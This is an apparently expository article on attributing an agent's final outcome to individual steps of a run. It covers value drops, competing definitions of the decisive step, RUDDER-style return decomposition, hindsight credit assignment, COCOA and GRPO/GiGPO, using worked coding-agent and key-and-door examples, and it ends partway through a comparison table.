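# Attributing final outcomes to specific steps in long agent trajectories

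## What does it mean for one step to decide an outcome?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that pursues a task by repeatedly observing its surroundings and acting, until the task is over or its budget runs out. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model that opens files, edits code and runs commands to fix a bug. Bug-fixing runs can be long. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 150 repair tasks to a coding agent whose runs averaged 61 steps. At the end of each run, the official tests either accepted or rejected the repair. Outcome attribution is the attempt to work out which steps were responsible for that result.

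In 1961, Marvin Minsky described the problem of attributing an outcome to specific steps, observing that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, call this problem credit assignment. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) review their work in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) called the version for language-model agents automated failure attribution. They also released Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, each with a human label for the agent and the step at fault. Papers in this newer line of research do not all use terms like "the decisive step" or "the root cause" in the same way, so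 two methods can disagree about a run simply because they answer different questions.

### Trajectories, policies and values

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's observations and actions over one complete run. Reinforcement learning researchers also call it an episode. For a language-model agent, a transcript is the same record in readable text, with its messages, tool calls and tool outputs. The action at step t is aₜ, and the history hₜ is everything in the record up to and including step t, so h₀ is just the task. The policy, π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from the history. It is often random, so the same model may act differently when given the same history twice.

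The outcome is the final verdict, Y, which equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. More generally, it is a return, the sum of the rewards the agent collects along the way, often with later rewards discounted. A pass/fail verdict is the special case in which the only reward comes at the end.

Three further quantities describe expected outcomes from a given point in the run. The value V(hₜ) is the expected outcome if the same agent continues from hₜ. With a pass/fail verdict, this is the probability of success. The action value Q(hₜ₋₁, aₜ) is the expected outcome if the agent takes action aₜ after hₜ₋₁ and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(hₜ₋₁, aₜ) = Q(hₜ₋₁, aₜ) − V(hₜ₋₁), is how much better or worse that action is than what this agent does on average at that point.

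A single verdict determines almost none of these quantities. If a run of sixty steps fails, the cause could have been one fatal error at step 3, a slow build-up of small errors, a task that this agent would have failed whatever it did, or bad luck. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) illustrates the role of luck with two people who buy lottery tickets, one of whom wins. The winner's choice of numbers led to the prize, but the expected prize was the same for both people, so the choice deserves no credit.

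A step can also be part of a successful trajectory and deserve no credit for the outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small world in which the first action alone determines whether the agent gets its reward. After a good first action, every later action has an action value of 1, the highest possible, but an advantage of zero, because any alternative would have worked equally well.

### A failed run in five steps

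Suppose a coding agent fixes a particular bug in 60% of its attempts, and one attempt goes as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards | Value drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.60 | | |
| 1 | Reproduces the bug | 0.60 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Reads a helper function and concludes, wrongly, that the fault lies there | 0.15 | 0.45 | 75% |
| 3 | Edits the helper function | 0.15 | 0 | 0% |
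| 4 | Runs the tests and sees one fail | 0.05 | 0.10 | 17% |
| 5 | Submits the repair anyway | 0 | 0.05 | 8% |

The value drop at a step is the value just before it minus the value just after it, Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). Added up over the run, the drops give

(0.60 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.15) + (0.15 − 0.15) + (0.15 − 0.05) + (0.05 − 0) = 0.60.

Each value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes to V(h₀) − Y, the initial chance of success minus the outcome. On a failed run, Y is 0, so the drops sum to the initial chance, here 0.60. Dividing each drop by 0.60 gives shares that sum to one. Shen and colleagues, who measured such curves for real coding agents, treat these shares as graded responsibility. A step that raises the chance of success receives a negative share.

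Step 3 gets a zero even though the agent damages working code there, because the value after step 2 already accounted for that edit. Once the agent had settled on its diagnosis, it was going to make that edit, or one just as useless, in nearly every continuation. For the same reason, the measure can miss an error that is plain to a human reader. If the agent had adopted the wrong diagnosis on every attempt, its chance of success would have been 0.15 from the start, and step 2 would show no drop. Only the small drops at steps 4 and 5 would remain. When the initial chance is even lower, there is hardly any loss to assign, and Shen and colleagues regard a task with a pass rate of one in eight or less as doomed, with no decisive step to locate.

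If the repository and the tests behave identically every time, the drop at a step equals the negative of the action's advantage. At step 2, the agent did 0.45 worse than it does on average from that point. Pan and Schölkopf derive the corresponding identity for returns in a deterministic world. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the decomposition to agents that see only part of their surroundings and act on histories.

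In a world with chance in it, the identity needs a second term. Suppose the test run at step 4 depends on a server that answers half the time. With an answer the chance of success would rise to 0.25, and without one it falls to 0.05. The action value of running the tests is the average of the two, 0.15, exactly the value before the step. The action has an advantage of zero and the entire drop of 0.10 is luck. In symbols, with Bₜ = V(hₜ) − Q(hₜ₋₁, aₜ) for the luck at step t, the outcome is Y = V(h₀) + Σ(Aₜ + Bₜ). A value drop taken by itself does not separate the two, which matters for anyone who wants to blame the agent for it. (Return redistribution, a family of training methods, moves a late reward back to earlier steps in a similar spirit.)

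### Four candidates for the decisive step

By the largest value drop, the decisive step of this run is step 2. Shen and colleagues use the term in that sense.

The first symptom is step 4, where the failing test makes the problem visible, though definitions of the symptom vary too. Shen and colleagues use the first explicit failure signal after the agent's first edit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) places the symptom where the agent presents its faulty result as final or the run ends, which here would be step 5. The paper contrasts this with the origin, the earliest deviation whose consequences reach the failure. In the 95 failed runs it examined, the median distance from origin to symptom was 67% of the run. Human labels for the decisive step were available for 88 of those runs, and the origin came before the labelled step in 37 of them. A language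 model identified the origins, so these figures depend on one model's judgement, but they suggest that someone who starts debugging at the visible failure may have to go back a long way.

The point of no return is the earliest step after which the chance of success stays at or near zero. A strict reading gives step 5. If anything up to 0.10 counts as near zero, the answer is step 4, and with a tolerance of 0.20 it is step 2, so the tolerance is part of the definition. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails, so mistakes from which the system could still recover do not count. If one component invents a fact and a later component responsible for checking it misses the error, the paper attributes the failure to the checker. In the five-step run, this definition moves the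 blame from the diagnosis to the submission, because the agent might still have recovered until then.

A definition of a decisive step must also specify for whom success has become impossible. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that serve airline and retail customers by changing a database. They call an action decisive only if even the reference solution can no longer reach the goal after it. The coding agent never takes such an action, since a competent programmer could undo its edit in a minute. It stops with the work undone. For failures by omission of this kind, Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gives up, which they acknowledge is a convention. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of their 596 failures, and for the rest there is no good answer to the question of which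 step made success unreachable.

The remaining candidate is the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. Who&When uses this definition, and several later papers build on it. The intended answer is presumably step 2, because step 1 was harmless, step 2 was the first mistake, and the repair would have gone through with the right diagnosis. However, the term "correction" is a problem for this definition.

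### What correcting a step leaves open

Zhang and colleagues keep everything before the mistake, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and suppose that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This supposition leaves out the agent's randomness. If everything after the corrected step goes right, then correcting the edit at step 3 would rescue the run too, and so would correcting the submission at step 5. Where mistakes are reversible, nearly all of them therefore count as decisive, and because the rule is to take the earliest, the definition comes close to "the first mistake".

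Other papers let the agent continue by itself. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) assumes an oracle supplies the ideal action at one step, then simulates the remaining steps under the same policies. The outcome then depends on chance. Suppose that at step 2 the agent reaches the right diagnosis 60% of the time and then succeeds in 90% of runs, and otherwise reaches the wrong one and succeeds in 15%. (This agrees with the table: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60.) Even with the right diagnosis inserted, 10% of runs fail, and 15% succeed with the wrong one left in place. A single rerun can therefore miss a good correction or credit a useless one. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from this concern.

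Blaming the earliest step whose replacement leads to success makes the problem worse. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step for which some replacement leads to success after the agent resamples the later steps. *ReCast* (2026) similarly treats the earliest step whose corrected rerun succeeds as the unique root cause. Taken literally, these definitions can select step 1, even though it was harmless. If the agent reads the bug report there instead of reproducing the bug, which is equally harmless, the rerun succeeds with probability 0.60 because the agent gets a second chance at the diagnosis. The chance that at least one of five such reruns succeeds is about 99% (1 − 0.4⁵). In practice, *HPFA* searches among the points where the failed run diverges from a successful one, which should reduce the risk of this error, but its definition doesn't rule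 the error out.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes this difficulty and reverses the rule. It redraws one step from the agent's own policy, lets the run continue, and chooses the latest step at which redrawing has an effect distinguishable from zero. In the example, redrawing step 1 or step 2 gives a success rate of 0.60, redrawing step 3 or step 4 gives 0.15, and redrawing step 5 gives 0.05. With a handful of reruns per step, the rule would probably choose step 2. With thousands, it would choose step 5, because even a 5% chance of rescue would then be distinguishable from zero.

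Comparing success rates is more stable than looking for a flip. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a correction by the success rate that follows it minus the success rate when the agent's original action is replayed from the same point. For the diagnosis at step 2, the score is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, but the value drop was only 0.45. Both numbers are correct. The score compares the wrong diagnosis with the right one, while the value drop compares it with the mixture of right and wrong diagnoses that this agent produces on average. *ReplayRCA* also accepts any step at which an intervention works, not just the earliest, and a run may have several such steps.

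A failed run may also have no single decisive step. If the task had contained two separate bugs and the agent had misjudged both, correcting either diagnosis alone would leave a failing test. *FALAT* (2026) therefore replaces the decisive step with a minimal set of steps that, when corrected together, recover the outcome. *DoVer* (2025) points to agents that abandon one approach and start another within the same run, where each attempt can have its own decisive error. People also disagree about what a correct run would have looked like. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three screened experts independently annotated 289 execution logs, and they disagreed about the steps at fault in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code.

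### What the attribution is for

The right definition depends on how the answer will be used. Training aims to improve the policy. Policy-gradient methods, a standard family of learning algorithms, make each action more or less probable in proportion to its estimated advantage, so they need credit measured relative to the agent's current behaviour. Individual estimates can be noisy as long as the errors average out over many runs, although Pignatelli and colleagues note that poor estimates slow learning and can misdirect the policy.

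In debugging, a developer has one failed run and wants to know what to change. Zhang and colleagues have this purpose in mind, with developers evaluating a system, finding the component at fault, improving it, and evaluating the system again. The developer of the coding agent might improve how it diagnoses bugs, or forbid it from submitting while a test is failing. The second change addresses step 5, which accounts for 8% of the loss, but it may still be easier to implement and more reliable.

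Understanding the agent is harder, because it concerns runs that have not happened yet. A strategy is a stable pattern in an agent's choices across many situations that predicts what it would do if circumstances changed. The coding agent may tend to blame whichever function the error message names first, or it may have no such tendency and have drawn an unlucky sample at step 2. The table would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, one would have to alter the error message, or collect other tasks in which the first-named function is not at fault, and check whether the agent blames the function named first.

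Here, the opposite of a strategy is a local correlate, a step or feature that goes with the outcome in the recorded runs even if neither the agent's strategy nor the outcome depends on it. Pignatelli and colleagues draw a related contrast between action values, which capture statistical correlation and are relatively easy to learn, and causal influence, which is hard to establish but holds up better when the data change. Run length is a simple example of a local correlate. On the airline tasks of Naagarajan and Streif, failing runs tended to be longer than successful ones, and length alone separated the two fairly well, but on the retail tasks of the same benchmark, failing runs were slightly shorter.

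## How does return decomposition spread an outcome over the steps?

Return decomposition methods learn from recorded runs how to split a run's return into a separate reward for each step. Researchers developed them to speed up training. When the only reward comes at the end of a long run, an agent needs many runs to find out which early actions helped earn it. Moving the reward to those actions would let the agent learn from them directly. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method that most later work builds on or is compared with.

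"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" starts from the weaknesses of the two standard ways to estimate an action value. Monte Carlo estimation averages the returns of all episodes in which the agent took the action, and chance events later in the episode make those averages noisy. Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate towards the estimate at the next step, so a late reward is slow to affect the estimates for earlier steps. The paper proves that the number of updates needed to correct the error in these estimates grows exponentially with the delay.

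### Moving a late reward to earlier steps

In one of the paper's examples, an agent must take a key to open a door. Suppose the episode has three steps. At step 1 the agent takes the key half the time. At step 2 it walks down a corridor. At step 3 it tries the door 80% of the time and otherwise walks away. At the end it receives a reward of 10 if it opened the door with the key, and 0 otherwise.

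Taking the key has an action value of 8, because the agent goes on to try the door 80% of the time. The action value stays at 8 in the corridor, then becomes 10 if the agent tries the door or 0 if it walks away. RUDDER's ideal reward for a step is the change in action value from the previous step, with the first step's change measured from zero.

| Episode | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
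| Takes the key, tries the door | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Takes the key, walks away | 8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Leaves the key, tries the door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward, an agent that takes the key gets a return of 10 in some episodes and 0 in others, so it has to average over many episodes to estimate the expected return of 8. Under the new reward, it receives 8 immediately in every episode. The later rewards average to zero (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0), so the agent has no further expected return to estimate.

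Three theorems support this construction. A reward redistribution changes when the agent receives its reward but keeps the total for every episode the same. The old and new processes are therefore return-equivalent, meaning they differ only in their rewards and every policy earns the same expected return in both. By the first theorem, they have the same optimal policies.

The second theorem concerns the best redistribution. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of the remaining rewards is zero. For a given policy and a reward that comes only at the end, this holds exactly when

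expected reward at step t = Q(hₜ₋₁, aₜ) − Q(hₜ₋₂, aₜ₋₁),

the difference between consecutive action values. Such a reward depends on the previous step as well as the current one, which the usual Markov framework does not allow. The authors therefore work with a wider class of processes, in which the rewards may depend on earlier steps.

This difference is close to a value drop with its sign reversed, but it handles luck differently. In the earlier notation it equals Aₜ + Bₜ₋₁, the advantage of the current action plus the luck in the world's response to the previous one. Good luck after one action is therefore added to the reward for the next. According to the third theorem, this does not harm training. Averaged over all the ways of reaching a state, the extra term is the same for every action available there, so the advantages don't change.

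Someone reading a single run does not have those averages. In the third episode above, the agent fails because it left the key behind, yet every step receives a reward of zero. The reader can see the mistake only after learning that step 1 earns 4 on average, so leaving the key put the agent 4 below average.

### Learning the differences from recorded runs

In practice nobody knows the action values in advance. RUDDER estimates the differences with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal memory forward. The network learns to predict the episode's final return after every step, and the reward for a step is the change in that prediction. (EDGE, a later method for explaining trained agents, also relies on a network that predicts the return.)

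*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes a training loss with two parts, the squared error of the last prediction and a weighted average of the squared errors at all steps. The second part pushes the network to register an important event as soon as it happens. Any error left at the end becomes a correction added after the last step, so that the total still matches the return.

A network can predict the return perfectly and still credit the wrong step. Suppose its input is the agent's full state, including whether the agent is carrying the key. At step 3, knowing that the agent has the key and is trying the door is enough to predict the return of 10. A network trained only to predict the final return can do so without using the earlier steps, and it then divides the reward as 0, 0, 10. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away". A later state that records an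 earlier action gets the credit for that action. This always happens in a Markov process with one reward at the end, because the last state has to contain everything about the past that affects the reward.

They solve this by feeding the network the changes between consecutive steps instead of the states themselves. The change in the key indicator is 1 when the agent picks up the key and 0 afterward. To predict the return at the door, the network must therefore have stored the pick-up in its memory, and its prediction rises when the pick-up happens.

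This fix assumes that the changes are statistically independent of one another, so that no later change can be used to infer an earlier one. For Atari games, the input included the current frame along with the difference between frames, and the paper still attributes the method's failure in Double Dunk to explaining away. Transcripts of language-model agents probably violate the assumption more severely, since later messages often restate earlier conclusions.

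### What the RUDDER experiments tested

The first experiments used small artificial tasks built for the paper to expose the weaknesses of other methods. In one, an agent must defuse a time bomb even though it earns small immediate rewards for running away. In another, called Trace-Back, only the first two moves on a grid affect the return. The right moves give an immediate reward of −50 and a final reward of 150, while any others give an immediate reward of 50. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes on average to learn the task. The fastest competitor needed about 35,900, and Q(λ), a temporal-difference method, needed about 187,000.

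The Atari results were more mixed. The experiments added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and trained agents on 52 games with three random seeds each. RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone in 32 games and had the higher final score in 29. A fair coin tossed 52 times gives at least 29 heads about one time in four, so the 29 higher scores are weak evidence of a general improvement. The gains were large in some games with long delays. Adding RUDDER raised the final score from 56 to 192 in Bowling and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. It lowered the score from 102,916 to 23,367 in Gopher and from 32,383 to 15,068 in Hero, where the paper reports spurious redistributed rewards.

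These results measure how well agents learn. The Atari evidence for the step rewards themselves is visual. In Bowling, the reward moved to the actions that steer the ball towards the pins, and in Venture, it moved to entering a room with treasure. Both shifts are plausible, but the paper has no independent measure of what each Atari action contributed.

### Other ways to divide the return

Uniform redistribution is the simplest alternative. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that credits an action in a given state with the average return of all recorded episodes containing it. It assumes that all steps of an episode contribute equally. In the key-and-door example, dividing by the number of steps gives 2.7 each for taking the key and walking down the corridor with it, and 3.3 for opening the door.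 The first two receive equal credit because they always occur together.

Least-squares decomposition makes a more specific assumption, namely that every action in every state has a hidden reward of its own and that the return is the sum of these rewards. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, have in mind tasks such as driving, where a person can score a whole trip but not every movement of the wheel. They choose the step rewards r̂ that minimize

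Σ (return − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

over the recorded episodes, plus a small penalty on large rewards. One episode cannot separate its steps, but many episodes with different combinations of steps may. The regression looks for the place where the agent earned the reward, which need not be the decision that made the reward possible. If the hidden reward is 10 for opening the door with the key, the correct answer is 0, 0, 10, and a learning algorithm must still work out that the key mattered.

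The regression may not find that answer either. In the key example, both 0, 0, 10 and RUDDER's 8, 0, 2 fit every possible episode perfectly. With a very small penalty, the estimator gives roughly 2, 2, 6 because those rewards are smaller overall.

On long episodes, adding up a predicted reward for every step also takes a lot of computation. Ren and colleagues therefore predict the return from K randomly chosen steps out of T and scale up the sum. They show that the resulting loss equals the least-squares loss plus a penalty on variation among the step rewards, with weight (T²/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)). The penalty vanishes when K equals T, and the method becomes uniform redistribution when K is 1 and all episodes have the same length. They call the underlying problem "ill-posed" because there are far fewer returns than steps, and some solutions that fit the returns well are of little use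 in training.

The experiments used simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with up to 1,000 steps per episode and K set to 64. The method generally learned faster and reached better policies than RUDDER or uniform redistribution. A variant without the penalty did worse in most of the environments, even though it optimized the fit to the return more directly.

In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) cut an episode at a random point and train a recurrent network to score the two parts so that the scores sum to the return. The reward for a step is the increase in score when the opening part grows by that step, averaged over the histories that lead to the same state. A part's score does not have to be a sum over its steps, so the method assumes less about what happens within each part. One or five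 cuts worked best. With no cuts the network learned nothing about how to divide the return, and with a cut at every step it lost the temporal structure. The method beat RUDDER on all seven robot tasks and was slightly worse than the uniform and randomized methods on one.

*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's prior knowledge. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and writes code that computes a few relevant factors at each step. For a humanoid robot that has to stand up, these include its height and how safely it controls its movements. A small network, fitted to the return by least squares, then turns the factors into a reward. On four tasks, the factors had average correlations of 0.12 to 0.53 with the true step rewards, compared with 0.01 to 0.22 for the raw state variables.

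On some tasks, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on the true step rewards. For the humanoid, the language model had added stability to the reward, which the official reward function doesn't measure. So the step rewards that train an agent best may not be the ones that produced its return.

The robot benchmarks also favour additive methods. Their designers start with a reward for every step, which in many of the tasks is largely for forward movement, and then hide everything but the total. The total is therefore a sum of step rewards by construction, whereas a pass/fail verdict on a software repair may not divide into steps this way.

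### Return decomposition with language models

*From Reasoning to Agentic (2026)*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, lists return decomposition among the classical approaches with successors in the field, and names RED and SPA-RL. The closest successor to RUDDER is *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group in Linz. It applies the theorem on action-value differences to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

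Their method uses the language model itself to assign credit, so it needs no LSTM. It cuts the reasoning into segments and, after each one, has the model compute the probability of the correct answer if the reasoning stopped there and the probability of a reference solution. A segment's credit is the increase in the sum of these two probabilities. Because the model only writes text and no outside environment responds, the method doesn't have to separate the effects of luck in the environment from those of the model's choices.

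A four-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, compared with 85.0% when trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that gives every part of a response the same credit. It also scored higher on the 2026 edition (47.5% compared with 44.2%) but lower on the 2025 edition (58.3% compared with 60.0%). Each edition has only 30 questions, so these differences amount to two questions or fewer, though there were also gains of about two points on two larger test sets. Training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as with GRPO.

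Ielanskyi and colleagues also compared the credits with separate value estimates, which they made by sampling many continuations from intermediate points. The two agreed fairly well, especially late in the reasoning. Leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of deleting a segment, instead tracked the model's gradients. The researchers explain that these scores contain no information about the correct answer, so they measure how a segment influenced the text rather than how much it contributed to the reward.

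The method's use of the correct answer is also its main limitation. According to the paper, comparison with a single reference could yield nonsensical values if a problem has several very different solutions. Software bugs can often be fixed in several very different ways.

Other recent papers use a language model to divide the outcome among the steps. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), a pretrained model breaks the score for a whole conversation into rewards for individual turns. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026), a "coach" model starts at the last step, attributes part of the outcome to it, and passes the rest back to the step before. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) moves reward along a graph of explanations, from an outcome to the events cited as its reasons and then to the reasons for those events, without changing the total.

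Some methods for language-model agents do not require the step rewards to add up to the outcome reward. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention to link later steps to earlier ones, and adds positive or negative rewards for individual steps on top of the outcome reward. This can change the total, so the guarantee that redistribution preserves the optimal policies does not apply.

### Does predicting the return reveal what caused it?

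Fixing the total leaves the individual shares mostly undetermined. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) spreads the outcome of a conversation over its turns by assigning a number, called a potential, to each point in the conversation. Each turn earns the change in potential, and the last turn also earns the outcome. The potential is zero at the beginning and the end, so the changes sum to zero whatever its values in between. In the key example, a potential of 100 after step 1 and 0 after step 2 would give the following result.

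| Division of the successful episode | Take the key | Walk | Open the door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward left at the end | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Equal shares | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Smallest least-squares rewards | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Differences of action values | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Arbitrary potential | 100 | −100 | 10 | 10 |

Each of these rules leaves the agent with the same optimal policy when applied to every episode. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies this kind of ambiguity in general. It shows that several common sources of data leave more than one reward function possible even when the data are unlimited. In the paper's analysis, the ambiguity is harmless if every candidate gives the same result in the intended application. That is the case for someone who only wants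 the optimal policy, but not for someone who wants to know whether the key or the corridor mattered, because the candidates differ on that point.

RUDDER's optimality condition removes much of the freedom in how to divide the return, since it requires each step's share to be the difference between consecutive action values. Those differences depend on the agent's policy. If the agent tried the door only 10% of the time, taking the key would have an action value of 1, and the same successful episode would divide into 1, 0 and 9. The key would be just as necessary, but credit would shift from taking it to opening the door, because the agent rarely chooses to open the door.

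Even for a fixed policy, a learned prediction may not have the causal meaning of an action value. An exact action value has that meaning if the history includes everything that influences both the choice and the outcome. A network trained on recorded runs learns which features are associated with high returns, and it may miss relevant parts of the history.

Suppose half of a coding agent's tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. The agent writes short plans for 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, and long plans for the rest, but plan length doesn't affect the result. A network that cannot infer difficulty from the task description will predict a 60% chance of success at the start of every run. It will correctly raise the prediction to 78% after a short plan and lower it to 42% after a long one. The short plan therefore receives a credit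 of 0.18, and the credits can still add up exactly to the outcome of every run. A network that identified the easy tasks from the start would give the plan no credit. If a developer made the agent write short plans for every task, its success rate would stay at 60%.

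## How can a step be credited by looking back or by comparing runs?

A return-prediction network gives credit to any step after which success looks more likely, including the harmless choice of a short plan. Two other families of methods work backwards from finished runs. Hindsight methods measure how much more probable an action looks given the outcome. Group methods compare runs in which the agent faced the same situation. Researchers developed both for training, so most of the evidence for them is success rates after training.

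### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare two probabilities. The first, π(a | x), is the probability that the agent chooses action a in situation x. The second, h(a | x, outcome), is the probability that it chose a, given that the run later reached a particular outcome. If the action made the outcome more likely, the ratio h/π is above 1. If the action made no difference, the ratio is exactly 1. By Bayes' rule,

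h(a | x, outcome) / π(a | x) = P(outcome | x, a) / P(outcome | x).

In the earlier coding agent example, the diagnosis is right 60% of the time. The agent succeeds in 90% of runs when the diagnosis is right and 15% when it is wrong. Out of 100 runs, 60 succeed, 54 with the right diagnosis and 6 with the wrong one.

| Diagnosis | Probability beforehand | Probability given success | Ratio | Action value | Advantage |
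|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.60 | 54/60 = 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 0.60 = 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 6/60 = 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 | −0.45 |

The advantage of −0.45 is the value drop from the five-step run with its sign reversed. With rewards along the way, the general formula is

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[Σₖ γᵏ × h(a | x, Xₖ)/π(a | x) × Rₖ],

where r(x, a) is the immediate reward, Rₖ is the reward k steps later in state Xₖ, and γ is the discount factor. The average covers all the agent's runs from x, not only those that start with a. A run can therefore improve the estimates for actions the agent did not take, if those actions could have led to the same later states.

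In practice, a network learns h by predicting the agent's action from the situation and a later state. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this turns credit assignment into supervised learning, but leaves open how to learn the probabilities efficiently from limited data.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on three small, purpose-built tasks, averaging results across 100 training runs. In one, the agent walks along a chain of states and can jump straight to the goal from any of them. The method learned to take this shortcut faster than a standard policy-gradient algorithm. When the agent rarely took the shortcut, the method also estimated its advantage more accurately. In another task, only the first choice matters, and random rewards follow before the result appears. The version that conditions on later states handled this noise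 best. A version that conditions on the return did no better than the standard algorithm, because it also had to model the noise.

The return-based version also shows that a training credit can describe a single run poorly. It gives an action the credit (1 − π/h) × return. A successful run with the right diagnosis receives (1 − 0.60/0.90) × 1 = 0.33, and a successful run with the wrong one receives (1 − 0.40/0.10) × 1 = −3. Failed runs receive zero because their return is zero. Averaged over all runs with the same diagnosis, these credits equal the correct advantages (0.90 × 0.33 = 0.30 and 0.15 × −3 = −0.45), but the runs that succeeded despite the wrong diagnosis receive the entire penalty for it. If the designer scored success as 0 and failure as −1, the advantages would be the same, but only failed runs would receive any credit or blame.

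### When later states give the action away

Conditioning on later states causes trouble when those states record the action. Suppose the agent writes a short or a long plan with equal probability, and the choice has no effect on its 60% success rate. Half of the successful runs have short plans, so the ratio is 1 and the plan earns no credit. But if the method conditions on the agent's final state, and that state includes the transcript, the state shows which plan the agent wrote. Then h is 1 for that plan and 0 for the other, and the ratios become 2 and 0. A successful run with a short plan therefore credits the short plan with (2 − 1) × 1 = +1 and the long plan with (0 − 1) × 1 = −1.

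Successful runs with long plans produce the opposite error, so the errors cancel on average. But the estimate is now about as noisy as a plain average of returns, and in any single run an irrelevant choice looks indispensable. RUDDER has the same kind of leak, although there the later state reduces the credit given to the earlier action. A language-model agent usually carries much of its history in its context, so almost every later state reveals the agent's earlier actions.

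Meulemans and colleagues responded in 2023 with counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which conditions on the rewarding event instead of the state in which it happens. In the notation of *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), an action's contribution is

P(U′ | s, a) / P(U′ | s) − 1,

where U′ is an encoding of the future step, typically just its reward. Success is equally likely after either plan, so both plans get 0.60/0.60 − 1 = 0. The right diagnosis gets 0.90/0.60 − 1 = 0.5 and the wrong one gets −0.75. Multiplied by the 0.60 success rate, these give the advantages in the table. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, the change reduces spurious credit, but the method still needs a learned model to answer the counterfactual question.

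*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* also checks methods against a list of desirable properties. COCOA correctly gives zero credit to actions that have no causal effect, but it can also give zero credit to actions that do have one. Suppose two medicines each cure half of all patients, but different halves. The average chance of a cure is the same with either medicine, so COCOA gives both zero credit, even for a patient whom only one of them could have cured.

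### Comparing whole runs and matching states

Language-model agents choose among a practically unlimited number of possible texts, so many training methods avoid estimating values or hindsight probabilities and compare runs directly. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the agent attempts the same task several times. The advantage of run i is

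Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean return of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

GRPO computes a single advantage for each run, so every step in the run gets the same credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites a software engineering set-up in which runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In that set-up, GRPO would give the choice of which file to edit the same credit as the formatting of the final answer.

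Feng and colleagues refined this in 2025 with Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which finds identical states across the runs and compares the returns that followed each visit. A step's advantage is the return after that visit minus the average return for the state. GiGPO multiplies this by a fixed weight and adds it to the run's overall advantage.

Suppose the coding agent attempts a repair four times. All four runs make their diagnosis from the same state, and runs 1 to 3 then share a state when they make their edit. The table omits discounting and division by the standard deviation, and gives the step advantage a weight of 1.

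| Run | Diagnosis | Edit | Outcome | GRPO credit for each step | GiGPO credit for the diagnosis | GiGPO credit for the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Correct | 1 | +0.50 | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| 2 | Right | Correct | 1 | +0.50 | +1.00 | +0.83 |
| 3 | Right | Faulty | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.17 |
| 4 | Wrong | Useless | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
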